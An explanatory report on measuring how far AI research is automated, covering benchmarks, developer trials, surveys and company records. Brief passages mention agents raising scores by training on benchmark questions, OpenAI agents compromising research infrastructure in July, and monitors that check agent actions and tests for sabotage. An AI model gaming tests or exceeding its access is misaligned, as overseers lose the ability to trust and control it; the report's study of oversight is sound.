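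Other tests involve building a model. In a post-training test, an agent receives a model that has only been trained to predict text. The agent has to turn it into a useful assistant within fixed limits on time and computing power, and is scored on the finished model's benchmark results. Of all these tasks, this one is closest to autonomous self-replacement, because its product is a better model.

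The test still covers only part of that stage. People supply the starting model, choose the benchmark and set the budget, and the finished model does not have to train a successor. An agent could also raise its score without making the model more capable, by training it on the benchmark's own questions. Good scores would show that AI can carry out a known training process without help, but not that it could invent a better one or decide which abilities the next model needs.

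### What a script cannot grade

All of these tests are graded automatically, which affects the kinds of tasks they include. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Tasks that a program can score tend to be less open-ended and require fewer value judgments. METR's tasks also involve no other agents and rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. AI research differs on all of these points. Teams share results and compete for scarce chips, and one bad decision can waste a large training run.

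For AI research, Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Coding is a substantial part of AI research, and the growth rate has held up under changes to the tasks and the analysis. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields. But the levels differ widely between fields, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. For example, a program might pass every test but be too badly written to build on.

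These tests include almost no open-ended goals. In the CORE-Bench and training-code tests, the AI never has to decide whether a question is worth pursuing. METR's evaluation-design task comes closer to an open-ended goal, but people had to grade the answers. Tests graded by people are slow and expensive, and experts may disagree about the results, so evaluators cannot easily run them on hundreds of tasks.

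Fixed tests also leave out tasks whose results take a long time to judge. A timer shows within minutes whether code runs faster, but it may take months of experiments and a larger training run to tell whether a research direction is good. Newsroom America notes that the speed of feedback matters for training as well. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Because tasks with quick, clear results are easier both to test and to train on, benchmarks will tend to show AI at its best.

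Results from real work fit this pattern. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. At that time, the best models had a 50% horizon of about a 40-hour work week on METR's tasks. Company employees know their projects much better than METR's contractors know the test tasks, and if this made them ten times as fast, a 40-hour horizon would shrink to four hours. However, Naam estimates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the benchmark are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real tasks, so a tenfold difference in speed cannot explain the whole gap.

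## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds people up

Long before AI can replace researchers, it should make them faster. The size of this speed-up is the most direct early sign of human-speed equivalence and superhuman speed, because it is measured while people do their real jobs, where goals are vague and no program grades the result. A large speed-up is also easy to interpret. A researcher who finishes ten times as many projects can spend at most a tenth as long on each, so AI must have taken over nearly all of the work. The speed-up is weaker evidence of autonomous self-replacement, because every measurement includes a person.

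It is hard to measure how much AI speeds people up because researchers can't observe what the same people would have done without it over the same period. They have used randomized experiments, company records and surveys. Their estimates range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold speed-up, partly because the studies measure different things.

### Faster tasks, more output, faster progress

Speed on a task is how long one piece of work takes with and without AI. Output per person is how much useful work someone completes in a month, including the parts done without AI. The progress of the field is how quickly AI models improve.

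METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours a day, four times as fast as before, and spends the other four hours in meetings. The coding would have taken 16 hours without AI, so the researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, 2.5 times as much as before.

Suppose six of those 20 hours went on dashboards and small tools that nobody would have built by hand, and that these are worth almost nothing. The value of the day's work is then only 1.75 times as high. If waiting for experiments originally took up half the time on the team's projects, the projects finish about 1.27 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The field as a whole speeds up even less if other companies gain less from AI. Someone could quote 4, 2.5, 1.75 or 1.27 as the effect of the same AI on the same researcher.

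### Developers who felt faster and were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known randomised trial of how AI affects the speed of individual tasks. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The 246 tasks took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined every task before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into more tasks afterwards.

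Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer, but misjudged AI's effect on their speed. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster, though Becker and colleagues found only mixed evidence for this.

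The study found better evidence for several other causes. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left AI little to add. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A less experienced person starting a small project might have gained a lot from the same tools.

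The slowdown is out of date, since the models in the trial are several generations old. The gap of 39 percentage points between participants' perceived and measured speed matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025, METR, where Becker and colleagues work, began a second trial with newer tools (METR 2026). It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The new recruits took 4% less time (−15% to +9%). Both confidence intervals include zero.

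METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

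Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the time AI saves, if they are the tasks it speeds up most. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds those two, the trial shows a saving of only 10%.

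Task times were also hard to measure. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while an agent was busy, and some could no longer say how long a task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. A fair comparison gets harder to run as AI improves, because someone still has to do some of the work without it, which takes longer.

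As a cheaper alternative, METR analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its own technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR divided that estimate by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio typically had more than two agents running at once, while the others mostly worked with one.

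METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. People use AI where they expect it to help, and the sessions leave out the rest of their day. In a sample from one employee, about 47% of the estimated hours were for work that would not have happened without AI. The judge also tended to overestimate how long tasks would take humans. Several staff members estimated their own speed-ups, and all gave lower figures than the judge did, so self-reports do not always produce the highest estimates.

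### What people say when asked

Surveys avoid the problem of finding people willing to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. But the median estimates of the increase in value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three ways METR asked the question.

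Estimates of speed and value can differ and both be right. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, even though the dashboard barely matters to the project. Value is more relevant to forecasting AI progress, but it is harder to estimate.

Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected, or overcorrected, for the usual bias toward overestimating.

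Anthropic's poll bears more directly on the speed of AI research because its respondents do that research. In March 2026, 130 employees from across its research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model. The median respondent reported about four times as much output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about exactly what the question meant, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. It still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

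The phrase about projects they would have worked on anyway should exclude the dashboards. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still think of the tasks they did with AI and how long those would have taken by hand. If Anthropic's staff overstated value to the same degree as METR's respondents did when they answered about speed, a reported fourfold gain would correspond to a gain of 1.9 to 2.7 times. This conversion is rough because the two groups differ, but it shows how much of the figure may depend on the wording. The surveys also need outside confirmation because the employees are rating a product they are building.

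### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records rather than opinions, covering 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and add to a project. In June 2025, the company's technical chief told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by pull requests.

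The company roughly met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers also compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times.

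Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods estimated average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that builds up with use, because they attribute much of the company's growth in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. In their main analysis, output jumped by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept climbing to roughly double after nine months, so a short trial would have missed most of the gain.

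The developers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The effect was much larger in newer projects (44%) than in those from before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant), which may help explain why Becker and colleagues found no benefit in mature code.

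Checking the code was harder to speed up. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, as AI reviewers took on more of the work. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure would miss code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

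Few companies have such favourable conditions. This company put no limit on what its developers could spend on AI, and the average monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Conditions at a leading AI company are at least as favourable, so the result may be closer to typical for coding work there.

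### How code doubles and releases barely move

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect beyond pull requests, which are still an intermediate product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

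| What they counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Excluding agents that work alone, commits rose by 140% and releases by 30%. The usual summary compares the 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which includes those agents. The 140% is the fairer comparison because the economists did not estimate the agents' effect on releases. As Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity*, they left it out because these agents cannot release software directly. A developer who used to make ten commits for each release now makes about 18, so either each release contains more or a lot of the new code is never released.

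Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without a matching increase in human work. If code and human effort count equally, and AI multiplies the code by *x* while human effort stays the same, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

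output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

Twice as much code then raises the output of the next stage by 21%. Three times as much raises it by 24%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%. If that output passes through another stage of the same kind, the 21% gain shrinks to about 9%. People at each stage still have to test the product, decide what belongs in it and judge whether it is ready.

The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need more time to find them.

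The 30% figure won't necessarily hold for AI research. An AI company can benefit from a better training program without needing app-store customers, and it can move staff to whichever step is holding up the rest. But it also has slow steps, such as experiments, that could cancel much of the gain.

### A trial that would settle it

A leading AI company could measure how much AI speeds up its work by randomly assigning teams to different AI models for several months. Assigning teams is better than assigning individuals, because when one person writes more code, a teammate has more to review. Each team would list its projects before the assignment and keep the same computing power. Judges who did not know which model a team had used would rate how much the team's results improved the company's next model. Abandoned projects would count too, so that teams could not raise their ratings by dropping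 projects that went badly.

The comparison group could use a model from a year earlier instead of no AI. Fewer people would refuse to take part, and the company would lose less work. The experiment would measure the gain from one year's improvement in AI, which is needed to judge whether AI progress is speeding up further AI progress.

The biggest obstacle might be having too few teams. If output typically differs between teams by a factor of about 1.6, then by a standard rule of thumb a company would need about 25 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold gain, and about 120 to detect a 1.2-fold gain. Having each team switch models halfway through would reduce these numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies run randomised comparisons of people and AI, but acknowledges that these take significantly more effort than staff surveys.

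Better surveys would be an inexpensive first step. METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey managers, who see the output of many people. It also suggests asking employees how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. In METR's own survey, where no one actually had to pay, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI.

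### Extrapolating the speed-up

Daniel Kokotajlo would still rather extrapolate measurements of this kind than time horizons, because he is less uncertain about what level corresponds to an Automated Coder, which he puts at about a twentyfold speed-up of software engineers. The weakness of this approach is that the starting point is uncertain. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. If that rate of growth continued, they would reach twentyfold in mid-2031. If instead Anthropic's staff gained nothing from AI in February 2025 and really produced four times as much by March 2026, they would reach twentyfold in mid-2027 at that rate. The choice of survey alone therefore changes the date by four years. Neither date is a forecast, because neither survey measures exactly what Kokotajlo means by a coding speed-up.

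## What companies' own records show

Surveys record how much employees think AI helps them. AI companies also keep logs of their agents' work, including which code the agents wrote, how each session ended and how long they waited for a person. These logs cover real research, but they mostly measure autonomy and are weaker evidence on whether AI speeds up development of the next model.

### Who writes the code

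Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure counts only lines merged into production. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic's system for crediting lines to Claude misses some, and automatic tools wrote part of the rest.

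In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. The share was 50% the previous autumn, according to Tom's Hardware. The two companies count differently, so the small gap between their figures means little.

AI can write a large share of a company's code without replacing that share of human work. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day and AI adds another 400. AI then writes 80% of the code, although the engineer writes as much as before. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, or 800 lines for every 100 merged then. If Claude wrote 80% of those 800 lines, the other 160 came from people or automatic tools. On these figures alone, engineers could be writing more code by hand than they used to. Comments from staff suggest otherwise,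 and one employee had written no code for about five months.

The timing of the eightfold rise suggests that AI caused it. Lines of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines.

But Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures how much code is written rather than how good it is. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to the job for that long,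 so the benefit was fewer errors, and the four years should not be counted as research time saved.

Code output is also growing rapidly outside AI companies. GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course for about 14 billion a year. Software has not improved nearly as much, and Demirer and colleagues found that releases rise far less than code does. Anthropic's extra code may have improved its models more, but as Tom's Hardware points out, the company's essay does not separate ability gains due to AI's help from those due to more computing power, more data and human-led research.

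### Success without correction

Finished tasks are a better measure than lines of code. Anthropic has a Claude model read Claude Code sessions and count a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

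In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option causing the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, compared with the usual two or three days.

Faults like this take up much of a research team's time, so the rise is good evidence of progress towards human-speed equivalence in engineering. A 76% success rate is still low for unsupervised work. If a project needs five such tasks and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that all five succeed is about 25%, assuming failures are independent.

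The 76% figure also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge recognised every real success but also passed two out of five failures, a true success rate of 60% would appear as 76%. A judge from the same family of models as the agent may well overlook the same mistakes. Anthropic could estimate this error by asking engineers to re-grade a random sample of sessions.

### People as the slow step

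Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Anthropic expects that once the two are equal, people will stop writing code and only review it. Review has already become a bottleneck, so an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Anthropic's earlier checks had missed all of these bugs.

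In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce that gives more detail on this bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents' total working hours passed those of employees in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. The Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out that these hours count computing and tool use, and that nobody has shown how much of that work was useful.

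Agents also spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person's input. By Amdahl's law, an agent that worked instantly would shorten such a session by at most a fifth. Greater autonomy could save more time, since an agent that asked for help half as often, with equally long waits each time, would shorten the session by two-fifths.

Employees can run several agents at once to lose less time waiting, but they then have more to read. In some teams, reading everything that Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. Setting up, directing and supervising AI made up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026.

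### Choosing the next step

Coding records are poor evidence of research taste. To test it on real work, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. It found a point in each session where the researcher took a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

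At 129 of these moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, 64% of the time. With so few moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had turned out badly, which favors any alternative. It therefore ran the same test at 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

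Neither result shows how often a model would beat a researcher at a typical moment, because that depends on how often researchers go astray. If they do so at a fraction *q* of moments and make a strong move at the rest, the model's suggestion is better with probability

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*).

If researchers take a detour at one moment in ten, the model's suggestion is better about 24% of the time. It would be better half the time only if researchers took detours at more than two-thirds of moments. The calculation is rough because many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and the 20% figure covers several models. But it suggests that in spring 2026 Claude was not yet better than Anthropic's researchers at choosing the next step.

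Claude's suggestions could still be valuable to a researcher who knew when to follow them. In the test, the judge identified the better suggestions with hindsight, which a researcher would not have.

Hindsight may also distort the judge's verdicts. The judge had the result of the researcher's step but had to predict the result of the model's step, which nobody carried out. A sensible-sounding suggestion can easily look better than one known to have failed. The 20% result rules out a judge that always prefers Claude's answers, but not one that favours them when the researcher's step failed. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model was tested on the same moments, but they could still mislead if newer models are simply better at making a suggestion sound plausible.

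Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a chain of such decisions, which makes the test relevant to whether a model could eventually run an investigation alone. But in every session, a person had already chosen what to investigate, so the test does not cover that part of research taste. Anthropic could make it more reliable by carrying out both suggestions from the same starting point and comparing the results.

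### How Anthropic's index works

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack.
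2. It organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people carried out this work and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude judge rated the work on Epoch AI's automation scale, from AL0 to AL5.

By August, AI led 26% of the work (AL4), up from under 1% in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, adds that AI was at least collaborating (AL3) on more than 90% of the work. These results imply the following breakdown:

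| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL5: no person in the loop | None |
| AL4: AI leads, a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3: AI does large parts under close direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2: AI helps a little or not at all | Under 10% |

The jump to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude improved. If AI could do 75% of a typical task in February and 85% in August, and a task counted as AL4 above 80%, the index would leap from almost nothing to over half, although AI had improved only modestly. This also makes it hard to predict when the index will reach 100%, at which point people would still supervise everything. It would get there by mid-November if the share kept multiplying at the rate it did from February to August, but not until early 2028 if it kept rising by the same number of points each month.

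The index doesn't translate directly into a research speedup. If the 26% of work at AL4 took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The total gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work at AL3, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the work at AL4.

Any percentage of "work" also depends on how much weight each task gets. A team may choose the design of its next model in one meeting and then spend hundreds of hours repairing data programs. Weighting tasks by hours, or counting them all equally, gives the meeting very little weight, even though a bad decision in it could waste an enormous training run. A list of tasks from July will also include some that people took on only because AI had made them easy. The share of work that AI leads can therefore rise without AI taking over anything people used to do.

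Supervision can also be distant. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people see only about 50 of the most serious. These figures show that people are absent from most individual decisions, even though none of the work counts as AL5. They don't measure how carefully researchers check the agents' results, because the monitors look for dangerous behaviour.

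Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, and the first edition covers the period up to August. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in early November that a report on the speed of the company's AI progress would follow in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It published figures on how much its researchers use agents, what they use them for and how often the agents succeed.

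Researchers' use of AI has grown quickly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents' total running time passed the staff's working time in June, and by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. These figures show that researchers find agents useful, but they don't measure how much the agents accomplish, because time an agent wastes also raises them.

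A drop in requests for help is better evidence, because it reflects problems that researchers can now solve without colleagues. Posts fell in one of the main channels where OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them.

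OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of output, as one would expect of an intern. But that fraction would be small even if agents did all the planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. Choosing a project can take a paragraph, while programming it takes thousands of lines. OpenAI also states directly that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is better evidence that agents don't do all the planning.

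OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate success rates. The rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. For example, if agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks, they completed fewer than 30% without help. OpenAI's definition of an intern also includes longer tasks that take a few days. The classifier excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome, so the true rates are lower if many of those sessions failed.

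OpenAI's claim can be true even if its AI is far from human-speed equivalence, because human interns also need help with a day's work. The AI intern matches a junior employee on tasks that someone else has defined. To reach human-speed equivalence, AI would also have to do the work of the person who defines them.

Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data less favourably. In his analysis, the 80% time horizon (the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time) stayed near 15 minutes on the company's real research tasks, even as horizons on METR's tasks grew rapidly. This is consistent with the rise in success rates, because agents could go from completing 20% of day-long tasks to completing 40% without any change in the 80% horizon. Researchers may also have handed over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement.

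A 15-minute horizon at 80% success also fits OpenAI's later report that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. Agents can therefore complete about half of the tasks that take people a few hours and still be too unreliable to do most of them unsupervised. The 80% horizon matters more for replacing staff, because someone has to find and fix each failure.

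### How far to trust the figures

CSET's researchers say outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies" for evidence on the automation of AI research, and CSET recommends collecting this evidence more systematically. A company can currently choose what to measure, stop publishing a measure that becomes embarrassing, and change the AI that grades the results. A commitment to publish the same measures on fixed dates would prevent some of this.

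Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results, because the figures show the usefulness of agents they sell. Anthropic published its index while preparing to sell shares to the public. But companies may want to understate automation to avoid regulation or keep their methods from rivals. Both companies disclosed unflattering results, including the 20% figure in the next-step test and the interventions that OpenAI's agents needed, so the records are more than advertising. Outsiders still cannot tell which results the companies left out.

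Gary Marcus called Anthropic's essay a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction rather than a system that improves itself. He is right that none of these records shows autonomous self-replacement, as Anthropic acknowledges. The records are relevant to human-speed equivalence, where coding is a large part of the job.

A more serious objection is that Claude grades Claude. This affects the 76% success rate, the next-step test and the index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements. AI could also appear to improve only because a new judge grades more generously. To check for both problems, Anthropic could have people and a rival company's model grade the same samples, and regrade old sessions whenever the judge changes.

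METR, an outside reviewer that Anthropic allowed to examine internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That increase is far smaller than the eightfold rise in code, though the two figures cover different periods.

Agent activity can also fall for reasons unrelated to ability. In July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after agents compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. Training activity dropped sharply, although the models were no less capable. Companies should therefore report such restrictions alongside their figures.

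### Other ways to measure automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen metrics and recommends using several together, because none is reliable by itself. Ten of them help to show how far automation has gone:

| Metric | What would suggest more automation |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI research ability | Higher scores, including on choosing which ideas to test |
| Comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone does better than the others |
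| Efficiency of computing power | Less computing power needed each year for the same result |
| Staff surveys | Larger reported gains across more research tasks |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | More influence over training runs, budgets and releases |
| Researchers' use of time | Less time on research itself, more on directing and checking AI |
| Number and performance of researchers | Fewer researchers, or wider gaps between them |
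| Distribution of computing power | A larger share for running AI inside the company |
| Capital share | More of the research budget spent on computing power |
| Permission lists | More important actions that AI may take without approval |

The other four concern human control. Companies would test whether their monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research, test models for deceptive or harmful behaviour, count real attempts at sabotage, and check random samples of AI's work for defects.

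Financial measures are among the easiest to collect, but they can rise without any automation. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on computing power, so its capital share is 80%. If it doubles its spending on computing power, the share rises to 89%, even if AI does none of the research. The share of computing power used to run AI for the company's own research is more informative. Anthropic has published a related figure. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, compared with about 12% when AI drove the research.

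The number of researchers can instead understate how close a company is to full automation. People may become more valuable shortly before that point because each one can direct more AI. A company might therefore keep hiring until AI can do the last tasks that require a person. Anthropic's technical staff kept growing while the share of beginners among its new technical hires fell from 27% in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, so seniority may change before headcount does. Anthropic was also growing and reorganising at the time, so AI may not be the only cause of the drop.

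Of these measures, AI's role in high-stakes decisions is the best indicator of research taste and autonomous self-replacement. Whenever a company approves a large training run, staff could fill out a short questionnaire on whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the answers would not show whether the decisions were good.

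Together with permission lists, the questionnaire would help show whether people's approval still matters. If people adopted 98% of the AI's recommendations unchanged, their review might no longer be needed, or they might be too busy to check. A company could find out which by having experts examine a random sample of the decisions in depth.

Companies may refuse to publish such records because the records would reveal research strategy and weaknesses in oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies share the most sensitive ones only with auditors or government officials. It also proposes that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

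## Trials in which agents run whole research projects

Company records mostly cover tasks that researchers hand to AI one at a time. In 2026, several groups gave agents a research problem, a budget and several days, and let them choose their own experiments. These trials are more direct evidence of human-speed equivalence than coding benchmarks are, because the agents must get from an idea to a conclusion without a person correcting each step. Agents did very well when an automatic score measured their progress, but badly when they had to work out what would count as a good answer.

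### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

People may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's April 2026 trial. The teacher was a small open model, and the student was one about eight times as large. The teacher labelled examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and was often wrong. The task was to find a training method that would let the student do well despite the faulty labels.

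The trial scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. The agents shared their findings and code, worked for 800 hours in total, and cost about $18,000, including computing. In the example above, the researchers' best method would bring the student to about 65%, and the agents' best to about 79%.

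The agents put in about seven times the 112 hours that two people would work at eight hours a day for seven days. At $150 an hour, which Anthropic paid researchers in a later trial, those 112 hours would cost about $17,000, so the two budgets may have been similar. But the researchers only tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones, so the 23% is probably not the best that two people could do in a week.

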